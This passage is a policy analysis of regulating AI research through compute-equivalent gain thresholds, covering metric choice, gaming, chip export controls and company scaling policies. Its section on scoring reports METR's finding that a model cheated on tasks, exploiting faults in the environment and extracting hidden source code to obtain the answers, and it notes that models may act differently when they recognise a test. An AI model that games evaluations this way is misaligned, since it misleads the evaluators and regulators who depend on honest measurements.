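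Question sets on dangerous knowledge give usable scores for models trained close to the legal limit. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, or about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP. A run of that size would need approval under the November agreement. Their ordinary model scored 43.6 per cent on the harder WMDP-Bio questions, well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Inspectors could therefore probably draw a baseline curve for biological knowledge, at least near the top of the range where a declarant may test new methods.

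They could not do the same for tests that require a model to act over many steps. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from September 2025, appears to hit a capability floor on The Last Ones, one such test. A new model trained with less than 10^22 FLOP would almost certainly get no further, so inspectors could not measure a gain.

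Partial credit helps when measuring stronger models. Evaluators count the steps a model completes on The Last Ones as well as completed attacks, so inspectors could draw a baseline curve through the earlier models' scores. If evaluators counted only completed attacks, every model before Mythos Preview would have scored zero, and Mythos Preview's gain over them would have had no upper limit.

A declarant can avoid the floor by starting from a strong existing model, if the technique works on finished models. The agreement's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training allows about 240 billion tokens on a model with 70 billion parameters, which should be enough to test most new post-training methods and many additions to the training text. A new optimiser is harder to test this way, because much of its benefit would come during the main training run.

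### How scoring changes the gain

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. It exploited faults in the test environment or used forbidden methods. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the time horizon two other ways, once counting them as successes and once excluding them.

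To see how this could affect a legal verdict, suppose the baseline model has a horizon of exactly 5 hours and horizons grow in proportion to training compute. The compute-equivalent gain is then the ratio of the two horizons.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon (95% range) | Gain over a 5-hour baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | 2.3 (1 to 8) |
| Left out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | 14 (2.6 to 2,280) |
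| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Over 54 |

If the threshold were 3, the technique behind such a model would be legal if cheating counts as failure and illegal otherwise. A treaty could specify how to count cheating, but much of the uncertainty would remain. Under METR's usual method, the range runs from no gain to a gain of 8.

METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. It says the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. To judge how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was, METR relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Inspectors who did the same would be using something close to a task suite.

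Small numbers of attempts add further uncertainty. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. If both versions were equally able, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 37 per cent of the time. Inspectors would need many more attempts to measure a gain near the threshold.

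### How hard evaluators try

Results also depend on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to bring out what a model can do. This includes how many tokens they let the model use on each attempt. AISI's estimates of how fast cyber ability is growing assume a limit of 2.5 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 100 million on The Last Ones and 50 million on each of 71 shorter hacking exercises, where all ten models they tested were still improving at the limit.

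McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually scored higher at large token budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. Testing with a small budget can therefore understate the difference between two models. Suppose a tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 points to a test score at any token budget. If a technique adds 4 points with a budget of 1 million tokens and 15 points with 10 million, its compute-equivalent gain is 1.8 at the smaller budget and 10 at the larger.

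They recommend comparing models at the same budget, and repeating the comparison across a wide range of budgets. A legal threshold would still require negotiators to choose one budget or decide how to combine several. Large budgets help show what a well-funded attacker could do, and small ones what people with few resources could do, so the choice depends partly on whom governments fear most.

The measured gain will be too low if evaluators elicit too little of the improved model's ability, and too high if they elicit too little of the baseline's. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

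### Cost and secrecy

Laboratory trials are too expensive for routine classification. The one by Hong and colleagues involved 39 four-hour sessions. If 5 per cent of participants succeed with the baseline model, researchers would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase to 10 per cent. Classifying a single technique with three baseline models and one improved model would take four groups, or more than 1,700 people.

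Automated tests are much cheaper to run, but harder for rival states to share. A realistic attack simulation could reveal which weaknesses a government considers important, and a country with access to it could train models on it. But if the government keeps the simulation secret, neither the declarant nor its country can check the result.

Even a developer that cooperates with outside testers may restrict what they publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's public account. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

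Public question sets such as WMDP-Bio avoid most of these problems by leaving out dangerous details, but this also makes them less direct measures of the harm the rule is meant to prevent.

### Can dangerous ability be separated from general ability?

If dangerous ability always rose with general ability, these tests would give about the same gains as a broad suite but cost more. To compare the two abilities across 26 chat models, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, combined 12 ordinary benchmarks into one capability score. They then compared that score with results on WMDP, which has biology, chemistry and cyber questions.

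The rank correlation between general capability and WMDP scores, reversed so that a higher number meant less hazardous knowledge, was −0.88 for biology, −0.81 for chemistry and −0.86 for cyber. More capable models therefore strongly tended to have more knowledge that people could misuse. The correlations with training compute were about as strong.

For comparison, ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, so WMDP seems to track general capability about as well as an ordinary benchmark does, although a combined score usually correlates more strongly with single tests than those tests do with each other. The models also varied greatly in size, so the results from Ren and colleagues are weaker evidence about two models trained with the same compute, as is the link Huang and colleagues found between loss and benchmark scores.

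More recent cyber tests show a similar link. The Decoder reports that AISI believes hacking ability increasingly comes from general improvements in programming and autonomy, and that developers don't need to train for it explicitly.

Filtering training text can reduce a model's dangerous knowledge with little effect on its general knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained a model on text from which they had removed documents related to dangerous biology. It scored 33.9 per cent on the harder WMDP-Bio questions, compared with 43.6 per cent for a model trained on the unfiltered text. On MMLU, which tests knowledge in many subjects, it scored 44.7 per cent, compared with 45.7. Its scores on three tests of common sense and reading comprehension were slightly higher.

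This experiment resembles the test case of adding specialist biology text, except that it removes text. If the filtered training recipe is the baseline, restoring the removed text adds 9.7 points on WMDP-Bio. The compute-equivalent gain then exceeds 3 if tenfold compute adds fewer than about 20 points to the baseline score. If tenfold compute added 20 points on MMLU, the gain measured on MMLU would be only about 1.1.

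Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering directly in compute. They identified individual medical tokens and prevented the model from learning to predict them. In the most effective version, they also hid these tokens from the model. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents instead caused only about a 30-fold slowdown. They saw no noticeable decline in multiple-choice tests on other subjects.

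The slowdown also grew with scale. If that trend continued, the filtered recipe would need more than 7,000 times as much compute to match the ordinary model at larger scales. Restoring the medical text would therefore produce a very large compute-equivalent gain on medical loss and little gain on other subjects. Loss on medical text does not measure dangerous ability, but the result shows that a change in training data can affect one subject far more than the rest.

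These findings are compatible with the strong correlations across models. Most developers train on broad collections of text, so a more capable model usually knows more about every subject. A technique that helps a model learn better from all its training text will probably increase dangerous knowledge too. For such techniques, a dangerous-capability test adds little to a broad suite. The test is more useful for changes in training data, which can raise knowledge of one dangerous subject while hardly affecting the suite's average score.

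Skills are probably harder to separate than facts. Hacking, for example, depends on programming and problem-solving, which are useful for much legitimate work. Filtering doesn't fully separate facts either. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still answer questions about dangerous biology when the prompt contained the answer, so a capable model with a search tool might recover some of what its developers had removed from the training text.

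### Score limits and unexplained gains

Scher suggests other ways to use capability tests that do not require a compute-equivalent gain. An agreement could require that new models score below a fixed limit on AI-research benchmarks and that code make up no more than 5 per cent of their training data. Inspectors would probably fine-tune each model during the evaluation to bring out abilities that ordinary testing might miss.

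A score limit applies to a finished model, so inspectors don't need a baseline curve and don't have to work out which technique produced the ability. But it would restrict research much less directly. A technique that cut the compute needed to reach the limit by a factor of ten would remain legal as long as nobody used it to train a model above the limit.

Scher also suggests that inspectors look for unexplained capability gains. If a model performed better than inspectors would expect from its declared compute and methods, its developers might have used restricted research. Inspectors would need access to the model, so this check would not detect an entirely secret project.

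Scher cautions that researchers currently have no strong basis for predicting how compute, data and methods will affect a model's abilities, and cannot establish an upper limit on what a model can do. Measured performance can therefore "only indicate a need for further investigation".

That caveat is a serious problem for a gain threshold, because a misleading score could send a researcher to prison if the score itself determines whether research is illegal. When inspectors use scores only to decide where to look, the same error leads to an unnecessary inspection or a missed violation.

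### Dangerous-capability tests applied to the four techniques

**A better optimiser** would probably be legal if judged by attack simulations and AI-research tasks, because the small models that a declarant may train would get the lowest possible scores even with it. The result would be falsely reassuring, since the same optimiser could make a large model more capable at both.

A biology question set might detect the optimiser's gain but would not measure it precisely. With 868 questions and scores around 43 per cent, the difference between two models has a random error of up to about 4.7 points in either direction. If tenfold compute adds 15 points, a true threefold compute-equivalent gain could be measured as anywhere from about 1.5-fold to 6-fold. The error would be somewhat smaller in practice because both models would answer the same questions.

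If the reference metric were a cyber or AI-research test, reinforcement learning for longer reasoning would almost certainly be restricted. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later exceeded that trend by a wide margin. Other improvements contributed, so these figures do not isolate the gain from reasoning training. The gain might be much smaller on biology questions that mainly test recall.

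Fine-tuning on cleaned mathematics text would probably be legal if judged by biology and cyber tests, because most of what the model learns would have little to do with either. If judged by AI-research tasks, its legality would depend on how much the mathematical skill carried over to designing experiments and writing code. The test would detect that improvement only if the declarant started from a model that could already do some of the tasks.

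Adding specialist biology text would probably be restricted if the reference metric were a biology question set and the new text covered the same subjects. The results from O'Brien and colleagues suggest that inspectors could detect the gain using models trained with only slightly more than 10^22 FLOP. The same technique would almost certainly be legal if the metric were a cyber or AI-research test. It might also be legal if the metric were success in a laboratory trial, because the model's extra knowledge may not help novices complete the practical work.

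## How the choice of metric can be exploited

Reinforcement learning for longer reasoning would almost certainly be legal under a threshold based on loss and illegal under one based on a broad task suite. Its developers, their competitors, and any government that wanted to stop them would notice this. "Gaming" the metric can mean several things, which differ in who acts, whether anyone has to hide anything, and how easily inspectors could detect it.

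### Four kinds of gaming

A declarant can choose the metric on which a technique's gain looks smallest, but only if the rule leaves the metric open, as the November agreement does. A company with a new reasoning method could truthfully report that the method does not lower loss, and leave out a tenfold gain on science questions. Inspectors could discover the omission by running another test, but they would need both models, not just the company's report.

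Even when the rule names a metric, a declarant may still be able to choose the evaluation text, the version of a test or the score level at which the gain is measured. If the metric is loss, the choice of text could determine whether the retrieval method RETRO was legal, and the choice of loss level could determine whether the transformer was. These choices are easier to detect, because a usable declaration has to state the text and the level, and an inspector can repeat the measurement with other texts and levels.

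A laboratory can exploit the metric without choosing the test, by steering its research towards gains that the metric misses. Suppose the threshold is based on loss, so the laboratory moves staff from work on optimisers to work on reasoning methods. Every figure it declares is true and it breaks no rule, so inspectors who examined its techniques one at a time would find nothing wrong. They might notice that its models kept getting better at practical work while all the declared gains stayed small, a pattern that Scher's check for unexplained gains could detect. But that would be evidence of a gap in the metric, not of an offence.

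Companies can lobby for a favorable metric while negotiators are still writing the rule. A company whose advantage lies in post-training would benefit from a loss metric, and it could argue that loss is easy to measure and changes smoothly in small runs. Because this argument is partly correct, it would be almost impossible to prove that the company was acting out of self-interest. Negotiators could learn more by working out how each proposed metric would have classified well-known techniques, then checking which of those techniques the proposer relies on.

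### Picking the largest gain

A regulator or a rival can also exploit the choice by citing the metric with the largest gain to restrict harmless work. Suppose a developer adds Icelandic text to its training data. The baseline data contain hardly any Icelandic, so tenfold compute adds only 2 points on an Icelandic reading test. If the new text adds 5 points, the compute-equivalent gain is 10^(5/2), or about 316. On a broad suite of tests, the gain might be indistinguishable from 1. A government that wanted to hold back a foreign company could truthfully cite the figure of 316.

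The authority could defend its choice of metric by saying that narrow abilities matter, which is sometimes true, as with weapons-related biology. If it had to name its metric in each decision, the declarant could at least reply with other measurements. Under the November agreement, the authority seems more likely to abuse its choice of metric than declarants are to report selectively, because the Research Controls division would decide what "significantly" and "dramatically" mean.

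### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, only one of which requires a second party whose goals differ from the regulator's.

The regressional variant arises because a proxy never matches the goal exactly, so anyone who selects on the proxy also selects for the mismatch. Suppose a technique's real contribution to dangerous ability is worth four times the compute. Each reasonable metric, even when measured accurately, differs from that figure by a random factor, typically about 1.5 in either direction. On any one metric, the technique has about a one in four chance of falling below a threshold of 3. If a declarant could try four such metrics with independent errors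 and report the lowest gain, the chance would rise to about two in three. If the regulator fixes a single metric, the chance returns to about one in four but goes no lower. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable, whatever measure the regulator uses.

In the extremal variant, the proxy works in the range where people studied it and fails outside. For example, a wind gauge reads too low once the wind exceeds what it was built for. The evidence linking loss to ability comes mostly from conventionally trained models of common sizes. A technique that helps only in very large runs, like those Josephson describes, has its main effect outside the range a declarant may legally test.

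In the causal variant, the regulator's own intervention weakens the link between the metric and what it is meant to measure. If a teacher trains students in general test-taking skills, their scores on two different tests may become less closely related, because differences in those skills used to affect both. A gain threshold could affect loss and ability in the same way. Better general training methods improve both, so if the rule froze those methods, more of the remaining differences between new models would come from post-training, tools and specialised data. Loss would then be a poorer guide to ability than when negotiators chose it.

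All four kinds of gaming are examples of the adversarial variant, but they need not involve deceit. Manheim and Garrabrant include cobra effects in this variant, named after the possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. The laboratory that moves its staff to reasoning methods is like the breeders, since it responds openly to an incentive that the regulator created.

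Selective reporting is already common enough in ordinary research that Davidson and colleagues warn about it. Authors may be tempted to use metrics and datasets that exaggerate their contribution. Estimating a compute-equivalent gain requires comparing the method with a larger model, and authors are more likely to make that comparison when it makes the method look good.

Under a gain threshold, declarants would want to report low figures instead, so inspectors could not take a fall in the average reported gain as evidence that research had slowed. But a company with customers or investors would still want to show them high figures, and inspectors could compare those figures with its declarations.

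### The precedent of chip export controls

The United States has already regulated AI by numerical threshold, and a company has designed products to fall below one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, decides which computing chips need an export licence partly by formula, and has used several formulas.

| Control | What the formula measures | Level |
|---|---|---|
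| Older control on computers | Adjusted peak performance, added up over all the chips in a computer | 29 weighted teraflops in 2022, soon to rise to 70 |
| October 2022 control on chips | Operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation, plus the rate of data transfer to other chips | 4,800 and 600 gigabytes a second |
| October 2023 control on chips, top tier | Total processing performance, alone or combined with performance density | 4,800, or 1,600 with a density of 5.92 |

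The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created a new category for advanced chips and required a licence to send them to China. Its stated aim was to limit China's use of such chips for military modernisation, including nuclear weapons, and for surveillance. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the interconnect criterion as a total transfer rate in both directions of at least 600 gigabytes a second, to or from chips other than volatile memory. Transfer rate matters because developers train large models on many chips that must keep exchanging data.

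The control covered only chips that met both the transfer criterion and the performance criterion, so a designer could avoid it by missing either one. Nvidia designed its chips for China, the A800 and the H800, around the transfer rate, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Export Compliance Daily describes them as products developed to comply with the controls. The chips were legal, so Nvidia could sell them openly.

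A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it had learned some chips outside the control could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. The new rule dropped the transfer-rate test and covered any chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, however slowly it exchanged data with other chips.

With that change alone, a buyer could still have avoided the rule by combining three chips rated at 1,600 to match one rated at 4,800. BIS therefore added performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A chip rated at 1,600 reaches the density limit of 5.92 if its area is about 270 square millimetres or less, so a designer could no longer escape the control just by replacing one large chip with several small ones. According to Export Compliance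 Daily, officials said the density threshold would capture the A800 and H800.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also created a lower tier for chips somewhat below the main limits. An exporter could send many of these to China without a licence but had to notify the bureau first, and the government then had 25 days to object. The bureau said in its summary that it meant the density threshold to "preempt future workarounds".

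The broader control was aimed at chips needed to train frontier models, but CSET points out that it also covers high-performing gaming chips and weaker data-centre chips. BIS exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres, but only if their total processing performance is below 4,800. It asked the public how to narrow the rule further.

Later additions covered companies' conduct as well as chip specifications. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security published another interim rule. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) corrected that rule a month later.

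### How far the comparison holds

The chip case supports the prediction that companies will design products to fall just below a numerical threshold. Nvidia lowered the specification that the rule measured and kept much of what its customers wanted. Under a loss threshold, developers would have the same reason to focus on methods that improve a finished model without lowering its loss. The case also shows that closing such a loophole can bring harmless products under the rule.

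The comparison fails on verification, because an inspector can check a chip's performance and area, which are fixed properties, without a baseline recipe or a set of test questions. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, argues similarly for regulating training compute because it is objective and can be verified after training. A research gain has neither advantage, since inspectors can only estimate it by comparing models, and the result depends on the metric.

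Commenters told the Bureau of Industry and Security that its 2022 chip rule counted "operations" without defining the word, and that the industry had no consistent definition either. The bureau agreed that the calculation was ambiguous and rewrote it. The 2023 document is also inconsistent. In one reply to commenters, the bureau says that it retains the transfer rate, but the revised limits do not use it and the bureau's summary says that it was removed. Drafters of a research rule would have many more terms to define than the bureau did.

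Mistakes in a research metric would also be harder to undo than mistakes in a chip metric. BIS could stop later shipments of the A800 by changing its formula, but a regulator could not stop a technique from spreading once researchers had published it. Giving notice of a change also has risks. BIS rejected a long delay before the 2022 controls took effect because Chinese buyers could have used six months to stockpile equipment. Researchers who expected a stricter metric could similarly hurry to publish.

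### When a choice of metric invites gaming

A rule with several possible metrics is easy to game only if someone has discretion over which metric counts, can foresee how the metrics will differ, and stands to gain from the classification.

Selective reporting and its opposite, deliberately choosing the largest gain, both require discretion over the metric. Steering, or designing around the metric, is possible without it. Nvidia did not decide which formula applied to its chips, and the formula was easier to design around because it was settled. A treaty that fixed the metric would therefore prevent the first two kinds of gaming but encourage steering.

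Differences between metrics are easier to foresee for some techniques than for others. Anyone who has read the research on post-training could predict that reasoning methods will show little or no gain on loss. It is harder to predict which of two mathematics tests will show the larger gain, because the order differed between OpenAI's models and Anthropic's. For a better optimiser, there may be little difference to exploit.

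A declarant that reports selectively can score the finished models on a dozen tests in private and declare the lowest gain, so it doesn't have to predict which test that will be. Automated scoring usually costs little. Prediction matters more to a laboratory that steers its research, because it must commit staff and money before it has results.

Developers have a very strong incentive to choose a favourable metric if the alternative is prison, but the choice matters only when a technique's gains are above the threshold on some metrics and below it on others. For Minerva, for example, the choice among its four benchmarks would determine its classification under a threshold of 10 but not under a threshold of 3.

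The claim that the choice of metric can be exploited is well founded for post-training and specialised data, where the gains vary widely between metrics, often in a predictable direction. The claim is weak for general improvements such as a better optimiser.

### Countermeasures and legal certainty

Fixing the metric in advance removes most of the discretion, provided the rule also fixes the text, the prompts and the score level. It binds the regulator as well as the declarant, so the regulator could not single out the Icelandic test. It is also the best arrangement for honest researchers, who could work out their legal position before they started.

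Researchers can exploit a metric by steering their work toward improvements it doesn't measure. The obvious remedy is to revise the metric when models improve in ways it misses. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends a mechanism for updating compute thresholds, and recommends using the thresholds as a filter that leads to further scrutiny. But each revision makes the rules less certain for researchers. A researcher three years into a project could find that the technique had become illegal. Drafters could apply a new metric only to techniques declared after a certain date, but this would leave some powerful older ones unrestricted.

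If the authority chooses the tests after it receives a declaration, the declarant cannot report only favorable results, but the authority can pick tests that put the technique over the threshold. Drawing tests by lot from a published list would prevent both abuses, but verdicts would then depend on chance. If a technique exceeds the threshold on 5 of 20 listed tests and the authority draws one, the technique has a one in four chance of being illegal, and two researchers who submit the same method could receive opposite verdicts. Alternatively, the authority could choose the tests but be required to give reasons and allow appeals, which would make its decisions fairer but slower.

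Keeping tests undisclosed makes it harder to predict how metrics will differ. This works best against techniques tailored to a particular text or set of questions, including those that rely on contamination. It does much less against steering, because people outside the authority would still know that the metric was loss, and that reasoning training barely improves it, without seeing the evaluation text.

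Secrecy also harms honest researchers the most. Suppose they can use a public practice version, but the secret test may show up to twice the gain. With a threshold of 3, a cautious researcher would abandon any technique that showed a gain above 1.5 on the practice version. The rule would then deter a lot of work it was meant to permit.

The chip controls drew the same complaint, even though they involved no secret tests. Commenters warned the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that companies unsure of the rules would "over-comply" and stop legitimate trade. Others feared that unclear limits on how Americans could support chip development in China would discourage academic collaboration. BIS denied that only a few experts could understand its rules, but it simplified the formula and clarified that those limits did not cover published information or the results of fundamental research. A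 rule meant to restrict research could not include such a broad exemption.

An advance ruling would protect researchers better. The authority would run its secret tests on a small version of the technique, and penalties would apply only to those who continued after an adverse result. A researcher who guessed wrong would lose a project but would not face prison. BIS similarly gives advisory opinions to exporters unsure whether a transaction needs a licence. The authority would have to replace its tests from time to time, because every ruling gives declarants some information about them. If it published the old tests, outsiders could check whether it had treated declarants fairly.

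A research rule could copy the notification tier for chips, which, unlike these measures, makes it less valuable to land just below the threshold. A researcher whose technique had a gain between 2 and 3 would register it, and could carry on unless the authority objected within a fixed period. Researchers would have less reason to present a gain of 3.1 as 2.9, although some would now try to get below 2. Honest researchers would have to wait for an answer, but they would know in advance that they had to register.

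## Rules that use more than one metric

A laboratory can steer its research around a single fixed metric because it knows what that metric misses. An obvious remedy is to add a second metric that covers the gap. Inspectors would then have more than one gain for each technique but only one verdict to give, so the rule must also specify how to combine the gains.

### Five designs

- A maximum rule restricts a technique if its gain exceeds the threshold on any metric, so the largest gain decides.
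- A minimum rule restricts a technique only if its gain exceeds the threshold on every metric, so the smallest gain decides.
- An averaging rule compares the threshold with the geometric mean of the gains. For n metrics with gains G₁ to Gₙ, that is (G₁ × G₂ × … × Gₙ)^(1/n).
- A staged rule starts with a cheap measurement, such as loss. A technique below a set screening level is legal at once, and inspectors run a task suite or dangerous-capability tests only on the rest.
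- A rule with separate thresholds gives each metric its own limit and restricts a technique that exceeds any of them.

The estimated compute-equivalent gains for Minerva, a language model fine-tuned on cleaned scientific text, were 1,700, 67, 5 and 5 on four mathematics and science benchmarks. Their geometric mean is (1,700 × 67 × 5 × 5)^(1/4), or about 41. The same calculation could combine gains measured by loss, a broad benchmark suite and a dangerous-capability test.

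| Rule | Gain that decides | Threshold of 3 | Threshold of 10 | Threshold of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 5 | Restricts | Permits | Permits |
| Geometric mean | 41 | Restricts | Restricts | Permits |
| Maximum | 1,700 | Restricts | Restricts | Restricts |

The figure of 1,700 is a long extrapolation. Replacing it with the lower bound of 67 reduces the geometric mean to 18. This changes none of the verdicts in the table, but a threshold of 30 would now permit the technique under the averaging rule. The minimum rule is unaffected because it uses only the smallest gain.

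### What each design gets wrong

A maximum rule catches narrow, harmless work. Icelandic training text could produce a gain of 316 on an Icelandic reading test, and the rule would restrict it if that test were anywhere on the regulator's list. Adding metrics can only make the rule stricter, since a new metric can raise the largest gain but never lower it.

A maximum rule is more likely to wrongly restrict a technique as metrics are added. Suppose a technique is truly worth twice the compute, the threshold is 3, and each metric differs from the true value by an independent random factor, typically about 1.5 in either direction. One metric would wrongly restrict the technique 16 per cent of the time. A maximum rule would do so half the time with four metrics and 82 per cent of the time with ten.

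The minimum rule has the opposite problem. It uses the lowest of several gains, though under most rules a declarant who reported only that gain would be cheating. One insensitive metric is therefore enough to make a technique legal. If loss is one of the metrics, nearly all post-training is legal, however much it improves the finished model.

The table applies the same assumptions to four metrics and shows how often each rule would permit a technique that is truly worth four times the compute.

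| Rule | Wrongly restricts a gain of 2 | Wrongly permits a gain of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One metric | 16% | 24% |
| Maximum of four | 50% | Under 1% |
| Minimum of four | Under 1% | 66% |
| Geometric mean of four | 2% | 8% |

Averaging looks best here because the calculation assumes independent errors, which partly cancel. In practice, errors would cancel less, since similar tests tend to err in the same direction. The calculation also assumes that the technique has one true gain, which describes specialised techniques poorly.

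Drafters can also lower the geometric mean by adding irrelevant tests. If they added three tests on which Minerva's training had no effect, such as history, law and translation, the mean would fall from 41 to 8.4 and the technique would become legal at a threshold of 10.

A poor result on one metric can also offset a large gain on another. Suppose reasoning training produces a gain of 10 on both a suite and a cyber test, but raises loss from 3.0 to 3.2. With an irreducible loss of 1.8 and an exponent of 0.093, the gain on loss is about 0.19. The geometric mean is then 2.7, just under a threshold of 3. A developer could exploit this by making a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Counting every gain below 1 as 1 would prevent that and raise the mean in this example to 4.6.

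A staged rule is attractive because it saves money. Suppose a loss screen cost $10,000 per technique and the full tests cost $200,000. Running the full tests on 100 techniques would cost $20 million. Screening all 100 first and running the full tests only on the ten that passed would cost $3 million.

A staged rule restricts a technique only if the technique exceeds the limit at both stages, so it is a minimum rule that runs the test that takes fewer resources first. Techniques that the first test misses never reach the second. Lowering the first limit helps catch techniques that improve loss only slightly, but it doesn't help with reasoning training, because a limit low enough to catch a technique with no gain on loss would catch almost everything.

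Drafters could instead use several easily measured signals in the first stage and send a technique to the second stage if any one is high. They could also send every post-training method to the second stage automatically. Either change would catch more techniques, but inspectors would need to run the resource-intensive tests more often.

Separate thresholds, such as 3 for loss and 6 for a suite, can correct for the field advancing faster on some metrics than on others. But dangerous-capability tests have no equally well-established yearly rate of progress, and the rates for the other metrics are uncertain and will change. Negotiators would also have several numbers to argue over, and a company would need to win a generous limit only on the metric where its own methods do best.

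A compromise between the maximum and minimum rules is to restrict a technique when its gain exceeds the threshold on at least two metrics, so that a single outlier is not enough. Minerva's second-largest gain is 67, so this rule would still restrict it at a threshold of 50. However, both of its large gains are on tests of mathematical and scientific problem-solving. Large gains on two metrics show that a technique is general only when those metrics cover different subjects.

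### The four techniques under each rule

The next table applies the single metrics and the combined rules to the four test cases. The threshold is 3, except that the rule with separate thresholds allows a gain of up to 6 on the suite. We assume the optimiser is worth four times the compute. Mathematics makes up a tenth of the suite and biology a twentieth. The dangerous-capability metric is the highest of the gains on a biology question set, a cyber test and an AI-research test. Under the staged rule, a technique is tested on the suite and the dangerous-capability tests if its gain on loss is above 1.5, and it is restricted if either result exceeds 3. The geometric mean counts gains below 1 as 1.

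M marks a verdict based on published measurements of that kind of technique, P marks one based on related measurements plus an assumption, and R marks one based on reasoning alone.

| Metric or rule | Better optimiser | Reasoning training | Mathematics text | Biology text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on mixed text | Restrict (P) | Permit (P) | Permit (R) | Permit (R) |
| Broad task suite | Restrict (R) | Restrict (M) | Permit (R) | Permit (P) |
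| Dangerous-capability tests | Unclear (R) | Restrict (P) | Unclear (R) | Restrict (P) |
| Maximum | Restrict (P) | Restrict (M) | Unclear (R) | Restrict (P) |
| Minimum | Unclear (R) | Permit (P) | Permit (R) | Permit (R) |
| Geometric mean | Unclear (R) | Restrict (P) | Permit (R) | Permit (P) |
| Staged, loss first | Restrict (R) | Permit (P) | Permit (R) | Permit (R) |
| Separate thresholds | Restrict (P) | Restrict (M) | Unclear (R) | Restrict (P) |

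Only one of the twelve verdicts on single metrics rests on direct measurement, and even that one assumes that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o. The combined rules cannot be more reliable than the metrics that determine their results.

Only the maximum rule and the rule with separate thresholds restrict both reasoning training and biology text. These two rules give the same result for all four techniques, but would differ on a technique with a gain of 4 on the suite and no gain elsewhere. The minimum rule doesn't clearly restrict anything. The staged rule restricts the optimiser and permits the other three techniques, so laboratories would have good reason to move from pre-training to post-training and specialised data.

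If small models score zero on the third test, whether the optimiser is legal under the geometric mean depends on how inspectors record that result. Its gains on loss and the suite are both 4. If inspectors record a gain of 1 on the third test, the mean is 2.5 and the optimiser is legal. If they leave the test out, the mean is 4 and it is illegal. Leaving it out makes more sense, because two scores of zero give no information about the gain.

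Most of these rules would not restrict training on mathematics text, even though Minerva's gain was above 3 on every benchmark in the earlier example. The suite average includes many subjects that mathematics training hardly affects. A maximum rule would restrict the technique if it covered each benchmark in the suite separately, so a treaty would have to state whether "any metric" means any suite or any single test within a suite.

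### Effective compute in company policies

Two AI companies have used a similar unit, effective compute, in their safety policies, though to decide when to test a model rather than which research to allow. Effective compute is the amount of training compute that older methods would have needed to produce an equally good model. For example, a model has four times the effective compute of its predecessor if it is trained with twice as much compute and uses a technique with a compute-equivalent gain of 2.

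In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic (2023) promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute. It defined effective compute as roughly the amount of compute training would have taken without improvements to pre-training or fine-tuning. However, its example of how to track this was cross-entropy loss on a test set, which misses most of what fine-tuning adds. The policy partly made up for this by also requiring tests every three months to monitor improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

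The policy also included a sixfold safety buffer, meaning that Anthropic aimed to design its tests to give a warning at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would be dangerous. Because the buffer was larger than the fourfold interval between tests, a model that passed one test should not have become dangerous before the next.

In practice, the buffer was hard to establish. According to an October 2024 review included in Anthropic's policy history (Anthropic, 2026), the company had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to provide a buffer. Existing techniques could not predict one with confidence, so Anthropic had relied on observation and rough predictions. A staged research rule would have the same problem, because drafters would need to know how far the easier-to-measure metric could understate a technique's effect on dangerous abilities.

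Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the fourfold figure but changed how the company would measure it. A model needed a full assessment if it met either of two conditions:

- Its results on automated tests in risk-relevant domains had improved by the equivalent of four times the effective compute or more.
- Six months of fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out its abilities had accumulated.

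For the first condition, Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pre-training on a weighted collection of datasets in subjects such as coding and science. It called this an open research question 20 months after adopting the fourfold trigger. For the second condition, it used calendar time because it had no more precise metric for post-training improvements.

Under this staged rule, either of two signals triggered the second stage. A time limit is crude, but it does not depend on whether a metric can detect a particular kind of improvement. A research rule could likewise require full tests of all new post-training methods every six months, whatever their effect on loss.

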